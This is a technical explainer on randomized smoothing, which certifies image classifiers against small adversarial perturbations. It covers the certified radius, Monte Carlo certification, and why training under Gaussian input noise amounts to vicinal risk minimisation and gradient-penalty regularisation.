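# Expected loss under Gaussian input noise as a training objective for randomized smoothing

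## What is a smoothed classifier, and why is its base classifier trained on noise?

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the ordinary classifier on them and returns the most frequent answer. The method assumes nothing about the inside of the classifier, so it works with large neural networks. The guarantee depends on how well the classifier performs on the noisy copies, so practitioners usually train it on noisy inputs too, which amounts to minimising its expected loss under Gaussian noise.

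### Classifiers, losses and adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns one of a finite set of labels. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so $d = 3{,}072$. A neural network computes a vector $F(x)$ of class scores, one per label, and $f(x)$ is the label with the highest score.

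A loss measures how badly the output fits the true label $y$. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the scores assign to the true label. Unlike the 0–1 loss, it varies smoothly, so gradient methods can lower it. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss over the distribution of inputs and labels, and its clean risk is that expectation on unperturbed inputs. Nobody knows the distribution, so standard practice is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest average loss on a set of training examples. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) point out in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* that ERM does not account for perturbed versions of the training data.

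An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$, chosen by an attacker, for which $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. It is often too slight for a person to notice. In randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise, the size of $\delta$ is its Euclidean length $\|\delta\|$, the square root of the sum of squared changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel value by the full 255 levels of an ordinary image file, a hundred values by 25, or a thousand by 8.

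Many defences against such perturbations were heuristic, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated length can change the answer. Before smoothing, these proofs relied on analysing the network's internals and did not scale to networks large enough for hard image tasks.

### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

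Call $f$ the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give once Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The notation on the right means that each of the $d$ numbers receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the base classifier $f$ colours each point of the input space by its label. Then $f$ returns the colour at $x$, while $g$ returns the colour that covers the largest share of a Gaussian cloud centred on $x$. A small region of the wrong colour affects $g$ only in proportion to its share of the cloud, however close it is to $x$.

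Let $p$ be the probability of the top label under noise. If $p$ exceeds one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ gives the same answer at $x+\delta$ for every $\delta$ shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This $R$ is the certified radius. The function $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse: from a probability it recovers the point $z$. So $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$ the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. Other values of $p$ at the same noise level give:

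| Top-label probability $p$ | Certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

The relation is far from linear. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds more radius than going from 0.5 to 0.75.

With more than two labels, a sharper version of the formula also uses the runner-up's probability $p_B$: $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. It can certify an answer even when the top label has less than half the probability. If the top label has 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2, the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is about 0.15. In practice nearly everyone uses the simpler formula, which assumes the worst case, $p_B = 1 - p$. Cohen and colleagues found that this usually reduces the radius only slightly, because the remaining probability tends to go to a single other label. The definition of $g$ and this certificate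 are still standard in recent work such as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026).

The certified radius guarantees that $g$'s prediction stays constant within it, even if that prediction is wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every input "cat" has $p = 1$ and an infinite radius everywhere. Users want a radius around the right answer, which depends on the correct-class probability under noise, $q$. For one labelled input, this is the probability that $f$ gives the right label after noise is added. When $q$ exceeds one half, $g$ is correct and its radius is at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$. Researchers summarise results over a test set in one of two ways. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that $g$ classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified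 inputs counting as zero.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The proof can be sketched for two labels, A and B. Suppose we know only that $f$ gives label A to noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p$. If an attacker moves the input by $\delta$, the noisy copies come from a Gaussian centred on $x+\delta$, and $g$ still returns A as long as $f$ labels more than half of them A. Nobody can map the decision regions of a large network in thousands of dimensions, so Cohen and colleagues look for the worst $f$ consistent with $p$.

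Such an $f$ must label as A a region that holds a share $p$ of the old Gaussian, and it does the most damage if that region holds as little as possible of the new one. It should therefore leave out the points where the new Gaussian is densest relative to the old. The ratio of the two densities at a point $z$ is $\exp(\delta^{T}z/\sigma^2 + b)$, where $b$ does not depend on $z$. The ratio thus depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it grows with that distance. So the worst $f$ gives label B to everything beyond a flat surface perpendicular to $\delta$, and label A to everything on the near side. (The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical tests.)

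Once the boundary is flat, only one dimension matters. The component of the noise along $\delta$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the boundary must stand at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$ if the near side is to hold a share $p$ of the cloud. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|$ leaves label A with the share

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

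which stays above one half exactly while $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the boundary is 0.64 away. A move of 0.3 cuts the share of label A from 0.9 to about 0.75, a move of 0.64 brings it to one half, and at 0.8 it is down to about 0.38 and $g$ has changed its answer.

The flat classifier is a possible $f$, so no argument from $p$ alone can certify a larger radius. But for a particular $f$, the certified radius may be much smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier on the real line that returns one label on an interval around zero and the other label everywhere else. The interval is just narrow enough that slightly more than half of the noisy copies of zero get the outer label. The smoothed classifier then returns the outer label at every point on the line, so its true radius at zero is infinite, but the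 certified radius there can be arbitrarily small.

### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random draws. Their procedure first runs a batch of noisy copies, typically 100, through $f$ and takes the most common label as a guess. It then runs a fresh batch, typically 100,000, and counts how often the guessed label comes up. It uses this count to compute a lower confidence bound on $p$ (the Clopper–Pearson bound, which inverts the binomial distribution) that exceeds the true $p$ with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the corresponding radius. For example, if 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897. At $\sigma = 0.5$ this gives a radius of 0.63, compared with 0.64 if $p$ were known to be 0.9.

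The procedure abstains if the bound is not above one half. This happens when the vote is close, when the small first batch gave the wrong label, or when there are many labels and the top one has only a plurality. The guarantee is statistical, since on any given input the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which $g$ can change its answer.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the true $p$ may be slightly below 1. The best available lower bound is then $\alpha^{1/n}$, the value of $p$ at which $n$ draws would all agree with probability exactly $\alpha$. For 100,000 draws, this bound is 0.99993 and the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)$. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives this maximum as about $3.8\sigma$. More draws raise it very slowly; a radius of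 $4\sigma$ would take about 220,000 draws, all in agreement. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of test images at radius 1.5 with $\sigma = 0.5$, and none at radius 2.0, which is just above the maximum of 1.9 for that $\sigma$.

Certification takes a lot of computation. Certifying one input took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with 2019 hardware. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) still give 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input as typical. Prediction without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of inputs.

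### Noisy inputs lie far from clean ones

The theorem holds however $f$ was trained, so the smoothed version of a network trained with ordinary ERM still has valid certificates. But $p$ is then usually low or belongs to the wrong label, because of the geometry of high-dimensional noise.

The squared length of the noise is a sum of $d$ independent squares, each with mean $\sigma^2$, so it is about $d\sigma^2$, and the length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.5$, that is $0.5 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 28$. The length hardly varies from draw to draw. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives that its standard deviation approaches $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$ as $d$ grows, which is 0.35 here. Practically every noisy copy therefore lies on a thin shell of radius about 28 around the image, even though the Gaussian density is highest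 at the image itself. In *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) explain that this happens because the volume at distance $r$ from the centre grows like $r^{d-1}$, which outweighs the falling density until $r$ is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For this reason, they replaced the Gaussian with noise that has more of its mass near the centre.

The channel means and standard deviations that Cohen and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 imply that a typical image is a vector of length about 29, which is about the same length as the noise vector.

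Noise of length 28 gives a certified radius of only 0.64 because the flat-boundary argument involves only the component of the noise along $\delta$, which has standard deviation 0.5. The rest of the noise lies in 3,071 other directions, in which the attacker's move does not shift the cloud. This noise does not increase the radius, but the base classifier must still classify inputs that contain it.

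How hard a noisy image is to recognise depends on its resolution as well as the length of the noise vector. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise on a 224 × 224 image has length 194, which is longer than on a 56 × 56 version with the same $\sigma$. The object is still easier to make out in the larger image, because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information and averaging them reduces the noise. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a smoothed classifier for small images can be turned into one for images of twice the width and height, which tolerates noise with twice the standard deviation and certifies twice the radius.

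A classifier has to learn to exploit that redundancy, but it has no need to when it is trained only on clean images. Cohen and colleagues observe that at moderately high $\sigma$, natural images and their noisy versions occupy almost entirely separate parts of the input space. ERM on clean images rewards correct labels for those images but does not directly constrain the classifier's predictions on noisy ones, which are the votes the smoothed classifier counts. As a result, certified accuracy falls sharply, as Lin and colleagues show on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

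### Where noise training came from

Adding noise in both training and use slightly predates the certificates. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) draws fresh Gaussian noise inside the network at every training step and averages over several draws at test time, but it gives no guarantee. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first guarantee that scaled to ImageNet. Its system, PixelDP, uses differential privacy, a body of theory about randomising a computation so that its output reveals little about any single record in a database. When pixels are treated as the records, the same mathematics limits how much a small change to an image can alter the network's average scores. PixelDP averages scores over noise draws, whereas the later method counts votes.

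Lecuyer and colleagues stated that the guarantee requires noise only at prediction time. In theory, one could leave it out of training, but in their experience this gave "near-zero certified accuracy". They therefore trained with noise, using the ordinary loss and optimiser and one noise draw per training example, and used many draws only for prediction. They explained that high scores for the true label at points around $x$ raise its average score and lower those of the other labels, and that the certificate requires a wide gap between these averages.

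Cohen and colleagues dropped the privacy argument, proved the exact radius given above and kept the training method, which adds Gaussian noise to each training image, with the same $\sigma$ as in the vote, and minimises cross-entropy as usual. According to Sun and colleagues, this remains the most common way to train for smoothing. Cohen and colleagues argued that the smoothed classifier will be robust if the base classifier classifies well under noise, and that smoothing therefore reduces the unsolved problem of robust classification to the "comparably solved domain of supervised learning".

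The certificate at an input depends on $q$ at that input, and on whether $q$ exceeds one half. Training lowers the average cross-entropy over all inputs and noise draws, which can be low even when the loss varies a good deal between inputs. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training could be improved, perhaps by training the base classifier to maximise the certified accuracy of $g$ at a chosen radius.

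## What does training on noisy inputs minimise?

Training on noisy inputs minimises the perturbed risk, which is the expected loss of the base classifier over both the data and the noise:

$$R_\sigma(F) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\ell\big(F(x+\varepsilon),\,y\big)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, and $y$ remains the label of the clean input however much noise $\varepsilon$ adds. As in ERM, an average over $n$ training examples stands in for the outer expectation:

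$$\hat R_\sigma(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\ell\big(F(x_i+\varepsilon),\,y_i\big)\big].$$

This training-set version has finitely many examples but infinitely many noisy copies of each. At $\sigma = 0$ it is the ERM objective.

With the 0–1 loss, the inner expectation is $1-q$, the probability that $f$ mislabels a noisy copy of the input. The perturbed 0–1 risk is therefore the average of $1-q$ over the data. In practice, people minimise the noisy cross-entropy, which replaces the 0–1 loss with cross-entropy.

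### One training step

A training step differs from ordinary training only in its second line:

1. Take a small batch of labelled training examples.
2. Draw a fresh noise vector for each example and add it to the input.
3. Run the network on the noisy inputs and compute the average cross-entropy against the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to the network's weights, and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

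Each pass through the data uses new noise, so 100 passes train the network on 100 different noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before standardising the pixel values, which keeps $\sigma$ and the certified radius in the original pixel units. They also flip and crop the images at random, as in ordinary image training.

One noise draw is a crude sample of an expectation over thousands of dimensions, but it is enough for training. Write $\theta$ for the weights. For a loss that varies continuously with them, under mild conditions the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

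$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\ell(F_\theta(x+\varepsilon),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(F_\theta(x+\varepsilon),y)\big].$$

The gradient from a single draw is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, and its errors average out over many small steps. Averaging over $m$ draws per example keeps the estimate unbiased and divides the variance due to the input noise by $m$, but takes $m$ times the computation.

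The 0–1 loss fails the continuity condition. For almost every noise draw, a tiny change in the weights does not change the predicted label, so the gradient of the loss is zero. The average of these gradients is therefore zero, even where the gradient of the perturbed 0–1 risk is not.

### An ordinary risk on a blurred distribution

The perturbed risk looks like a new kind of objective, but it is an ordinary risk on different data. Let $z = x+\varepsilon$ be a noisy input. If the clean inputs have density $p$ and the noise has density $\varphi_\sigma$, then $z$ has the density

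$$p_\sigma(z) = \int p(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dx,$$

which is the convolution of $p$ with the Gaussian, or in plainer terms a blurred copy of $p$. Minimising the perturbed risk is standard supervised learning on pairs $(z,y)$ from this blurred distribution. All the usual theory of classification applies to it, including the existence of a best possible classifier.

That classifier depends on the probability of each label given the noisy input. Bayes' rule gives

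$$P(y\mid z) = \frac{\int P(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dx}{\int p(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dx}.$$

This posterior, $P(y\mid z)$, is a weighted average of the clean label probabilities. A clean point $x$ gets more weight if it is common in the data and close to $z$. The Bayes classifier for noisy inputs returns the label with the highest posterior, and no classifier has a lower perturbed 0–1 risk. At a given $z$, the expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the posterior, so an unrestricted model trained on noisy cross-entropy would learn $P(y\mid z)$ and return the same labels. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) aims to compute the same posterior from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images.

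Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, omit the factor $p(x)$ and derive the posterior as a plain convolution of the clean label probabilities with the noise. Their derivation averages over the noise as if it were independent of $z$, which holds only where the clean density is constant over the range of the noise. Suppose that 90% of the data sit at $-1$ with label A and 10% at $+1$ with label B. At $z = 0$, halfway between them, the posterior of A is 0.9, but without the density weighting it would be 0.5. Their theorems take the plain convolution as the outcome of noise training, so the difference affects how widely the theorems apply.

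Pal and Sulam also show that smoothing is a convolution of the classifier with the smoothing noise. For two labels, $g$ is the 0-or-1 output of $f$ blurred by this noise and then rounded. The training noise therefore blurs the data from which $f$ learns, and the smoothing noise then blurs $f$ itself. The perturbed risk accounts for the first blur and measures the loss of $f$ on single noisy inputs, without taking the vote.

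### A Gaussian around every training example

With a finite training set, the clean distribution is a set of $n$ spikes, one at each example, and the noise turns each spike into a Gaussian cloud. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues proposed this as a general principle of learning in *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), long before anyone used it for certificates. ERM uses the spikes as its estimate of the true distribution, which they call a very naive estimate. They instead replace each spike with a density over the example's vicinity and minimise the expected loss under the resulting distribution. If the density is Gaussian, this "vicinal risk" is exactly $\hat R_\sigma$. *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (2020) states that using a Gaussian vicinity is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise to the training samples.

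Chapelle and colleagues also prove that blurring the data gives the same risk as blurring the loss instead. For a linear classifier, let $m$ be an example's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. The 0–1 loss drops from 1 to 0 as $m$ rises past zero, and blurring turns this step into the smooth curve $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$. The blurred loss is 0.16 for an example at distance $\sigma$ on the correct side, 0.02 at $2\sigma$, and 0.84 at distance $\sigma$ on the wrong side. Correctly classified examples near the boundary therefore add to the risk, unlike under the plain 0–1 loss. The curve also has a nonzero slope, so Chapelle and colleagues could train linear classifiers on it by gradient descent.

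According to Chapelle and colleagues, how well the trained classifier does on new data depends on how good the density estimate is and how limited the set of candidate models is, and either can make up for a weakness in the other. They tested the effect of the density estimate on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 measurements per case, using linear classifiers and averaging over 100 runs. With ten training examples, the error was 10.8% when all examples had the same noise level and 9.6% when each example's level was set from the distance to its five nearest neighbours. The best support vector machine, a standard linear method, had an error of 11.1%. With 80 examples, the errors were nearly equal, at 3.9%, 3.7% and 4.0% respectively. Chapelle and colleagues chose $\sigma$ by cross-validation, for accuracy on unperturbed data. In randomized smoothing, $\sigma$ usually follows from the radius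 that the user wants to certify, so that value may not give a good estimate of the data distribution.

### The unrestricted minimiser is a kernel vote

Suppose there is no limit on the model, so that $f$ can take any label at any point. The best label at $z$ is then easy to find. Each training example contributes to the blurred distribution at $z$ in proportion to $\exp(-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Choosing label $c$ costs the total weight of all examples with other labels, so the cheapest choice is the label with the most weight:

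$$\hat f(z) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Every example votes for its own label, and its vote counts for less the farther it lies from $z$. Statisticians know this rule as the Parzen window classifier, and Chapelle and colleagues identify it as the minimiser of the vicinal risk. (This vote is among training examples and defines the base classifier. The vote that defines $g$ is among noisy copies of one input.)

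The classifier with the lowest perturbed 0–1 risk can mislabel a clean training example. Suppose one example with label B is at 0 and two with label A are at $-1$ and $+1$. At 0, label B has weight 1 and label A has weight $2\exp(-1/(2\sigma^2))$, so the classifier chooses A once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.85. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version. It defines the noise-trained classifier as the kernel vote and shows that, for any set of at least three training points, the vote can reproduce every possible labelling of the points below some threshold noise level, but not above it. The paper illustrates this with nine points in the plane, eight labelled $+1$ and one labelled $-1$, and noise spread evenly over a disc. At a disc radius of 1/8, no point's disc reaches another point, so every point keeps its label.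 At radius 2, the discs of three $+1$ points reach the $-1$ point and outvote it.

For image data, the thresholds may be far above the noise levels in use. If two CIFAR-10 images are at distance 10 from each other, a noisy copy of the first at $\sigma = 0.5$ lies about 27.7 from the first and typically about 29.5 from the second. Although these distances are similar, the ratio of the two images' weights is about $e^{200}$, because it depends on the difference between the squared distances, which is about 100. The nearest training image therefore almost entirely determines the weighted vote. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Distance-Based Classifiers* (2021) illustrates this small-noise limit in two dimensions, where the Parzen classifier turns into the nearest-neighbour rule as the kernel narrows and assigns the label of the closest example.

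If images with different labels are that far apart, an unrestricted model could bring the training-set objective almost to zero by memorising the examples. It would then give a new photograph the label of the nearest training image in raw pixels. In terms of Chapelle and colleagues' two factors, the density estimate is poor, because narrow Gaussians around 50,000 training images leave most of a 3,072-dimensional space uncovered. Good performance on new images therefore has to come from the restrictions that the network and its training impose.

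### Two points on a line

The smallest useful example has two clean inputs, $-1$ with label A and $+1$ with label B, each with probability one half. After noise is added, the data form two overlapping bell curves. The ratio of their heights at $z$ is

$$\frac{\exp\big(-(z-1)^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\exp\big(-(z+1)^2/2\sigma^2\big)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{2z}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

so the posterior of label B is

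$$P(\text{B}\mid z) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2z/\sigma^2)}.$$

At $z = 0.5$, the posterior probability of B is 0.98 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.73 for $\sigma = 1$. The Bayes classifier returns B when $z$ is positive and A when it is negative, for every $\sigma$. It errs when the noise moves an input across zero, a distance of 1, which happens with probability $\Phi(-1/\sigma)$.

The smoothed classifier built on it classifies both clean inputs correctly. At $+1$ the correct-class probability is $q = \Phi(1/\sigma)$, which is above one half for every $\sigma$, and the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\Phi(1/\sigma)) = 1$, the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any linear two-class base classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier $g$ is identical to $f$ and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary.

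| $\sigma$ | Lowest perturbed 0–1 risk | Lowest noisy cross-entropy | Error of $g$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |

(The radii assume that $q$ is known exactly. With 100,000 draws, the ceiling of about $3.8\sigma$ would cut the first one to 0.95.)

All four rows describe the same base classifier and the same smoothed classifier. At $\sigma = 2$ the noisy cross-entropy is close to 0.69, the value for random guessing between two labels, yet $g$ classifies every data point correctly. Perturbed risks at different noise levels are therefore not comparable. A fall from 15.9% to 2.3% may be due only to halving $\sigma$.

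Each noise level has its own lowest achievable expected loss, which is the risk of the Bayes classifier on the noisy data. This minimum cannot decrease as $\sigma$ grows, because a classifier given a lightly noised input could always add more noise before classifying it. Subtracting the minimum from the model's loss would show how much of that loss is due to the model, but the minimum is unknown for photographs.

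### Noisy loss, averaged scores and the majority vote

The risk can be 15.9% while $g$ is perfect because the two figures measure different things. Three quantities are easy to confuse here. To define them for one labelled input, we scale the class scores to be probabilities and write $F_y$ for the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

The loss on noisy inputs, $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon)]$, is the average of the losses on the noisy copies, and its mean over the data is the noisy cross-entropy. The loss of the averaged scores, $-\log G_y(x)$, is computed after averaging the scores into $G(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[F(x+\varepsilon)]$, often called the soft smoothed classifier. The error of the majority vote depends only on the label that $f$ gives to each copy. With two labels, it is 0 if $q$ exceeds one half and 1 if $q$ is below one half. *Bridging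 the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the soft and hard versions are related, since rounding each copy's scores to 1 for the top label and 0 for the rest makes the averaged scores equal to the vote shares.

Without that rounding, the three can disagree. Consider two inputs in a two-label problem:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-label score on noisy copies | 0.51 on 60%, 0.01 on 40% | 0.99 on 40%, 0.45 on 60% |
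| Loss on noisy inputs | 2.25 | 0.48 |
| Averaged score of the correct label | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Loss of the averaged scores | 1.17 | 0.41 |
| Majority vote | right ($q = 0.6$) | wrong ($q = 0.4$) |

Both losses are much lower for the second input, but $g$ classifies only the first one correctly. Cross-entropy depends heavily on how confident each copy's label is, which the vote ignores.

In both columns, the loss on noisy inputs is higher than the loss of the averaged scores. Cohen and colleagues use the fact that, for cross-entropy, it can never be lower. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) write out both risks and describe the noisy one as a lower bound on the other, but for cross-entropy it is an upper bound.

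The order of averaging also affects how each loss can be estimated from samples. Suppose the correct label scores 0.9 on half the noisy copies and 0.1 on the other half. A single draw gives a loss of 0.11 or 2.30, so its expected value is 1.20, which is exactly the loss on noisy inputs. The loss of the averaged scores is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Averaging the scores of a few draws and taking the negative logarithm gives a biased estimate of this loss. The expected estimate is 1.20 with one draw, the same as the loss on noisy inputs, and 0.95 with two. More draws bring it closer to 0.69, but the bias disappears only in the limit.

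In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out the same bias in gradients of this loss. They estimate these gradients with one to eight draws during training and use them to search for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues had suggested searching for perturbations that raise the loss on noisy inputs, but found such attacks ineffective. Salman and colleagues instead searched for perturbations that raise the loss of the averaged scores, and some of the perturbations they found also changed the majority vote.

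## When does this differ from ordinary empirical risk minimisation?

When $\sigma > 0$, the perturbed risk and the clean risk are different functions and usually have different minimisers. But a classifier's predicted label depends only on which score is highest, so the two minimisers can still give every input the same label. Whether they do depends on the data, the noise level and the set of models.

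### Linear models and fixed features

Noise changes the output of a linear model $F(x) = w\cdot x$ by $w\cdot\varepsilon$, which has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$. With squared loss, the expected loss at an input $x$ with target $y$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2.$$

This is exact at every noise level. The extra term penalises large weights, and Chapelle and colleagues identify the result as ridge regression, which dates from 1970.

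If we fit $f(x) = wx$ with squared loss to inputs $-1$ and $+1$ with targets $-1$ and $+1$, ERM gives $w = 1$. With Gaussian input noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the risk is $(w-1)^2 + \sigma^2w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$, or 0.8 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.2 at $\sigma = 2$. The scores shrink but keep their signs, so the predicted labels don't change.

With several features, the penalty can change the predicted labels, because a feature with small values needs a large weight to have any effect. Suppose the label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. The first feature is always $0.1y$, and the second equals $y$ for 90% of inputs and $-y$ for the rest. ERM puts weight 10 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and makes no errors. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the best weights are about 0.19 and 0.63. The second feature then determines the predicted label of every clean input,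 so 10% of the predictions are wrong. But on noisy inputs, the first feature alone gives the wrong label 42% of the time, and the second alone only 12%.

A similar formula covers networks that train only their last layer. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the fixed features that the earlier layers compute, and $\theta$ the trained weights. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, split the squared loss on randomly altered inputs into a loss on averaged features and a variance penalty. For Gaussian noise and unchanged labels, the split is

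$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(\theta^T\varphi(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = (\theta^T\mu(x)-y)^2 + \theta^T\Lambda(x)\,\theta,$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the features over the noise and $\Lambda(x)$ is their covariance. This is also exact at any $\sigma$, and it reduces to ridge regression when the features are the raw inputs.

For other features, noise changes the first term as well. For example, the feature $\sin(kx)$ has the noisy mean $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\sin(kx)$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the wave keeps 88% of its amplitude when $k = 1$, 14% when $k = 4$, and 0.03% when $k = 8$. A model trained with input noise gains almost nothing from the fastest wave, and using it still adds the variance penalty to the loss. ERM on clean inputs can use all three waves at full amplitude without this penalty.

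### Small noise as a gradient penalty

Most networks train all their layers, and then no exact formula of this kind is available. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, instead approximated the noisy loss for small $\sigma$. (Tikhonov regularisation is a general name for penalties on the size of a function's derivatives.) Expand the output of the network around the clean input:

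$$F(x+\varepsilon) \approx F(x) + \varepsilon\cdot\nabla F(x) + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^T H(x)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\nabla F$ is the gradient with respect to the input, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Put this into the squared loss and average over the noise. The terms of first order in $\varepsilon$ vanish because the noise has mean zero, and up to terms of order $\sigma^4$ this leaves

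$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(F(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] \approx (F(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\Big(\|\nabla F(x)\|^2 + (F(x)-y)\,\Delta F(x)\Big),$$

where $\Delta F$ is the sum of the second derivatives, one for each input dimension. (Bishop's printed version has an extra factor of ½ on the last term, which does not affect his argument.)

The last term has no lower bound, so it isn't safe to minimise the formula directly. Bishop's main result is that this term drops out at the minimum. Without noise, the best possible $F(x)$ is the average target at $x$, and small noise moves it by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. The average of $F(x)-y$ over the targets at $x$ is then also of order $\sigma^2$, even if individual errors are large, which makes the whole term of order $\sigma^4$. This leaves $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(x)\|^2$, a penalty on steep functions. For a linear model the gradient is $w$,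 so the penalty is the ridge term again.

The argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to reach the average target. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) gives the corresponding condition for a training set. The second-derivative term vanishes when the network fits the training points, and noise then favours functions that are flat around each point.

For cross-entropy with two labels, let $F$ be the predicted probability of one of them. Bishop's remaining penalty is

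$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\nabla F(x)\|^2}{F(x)\,(1-F(x))}\right].$$

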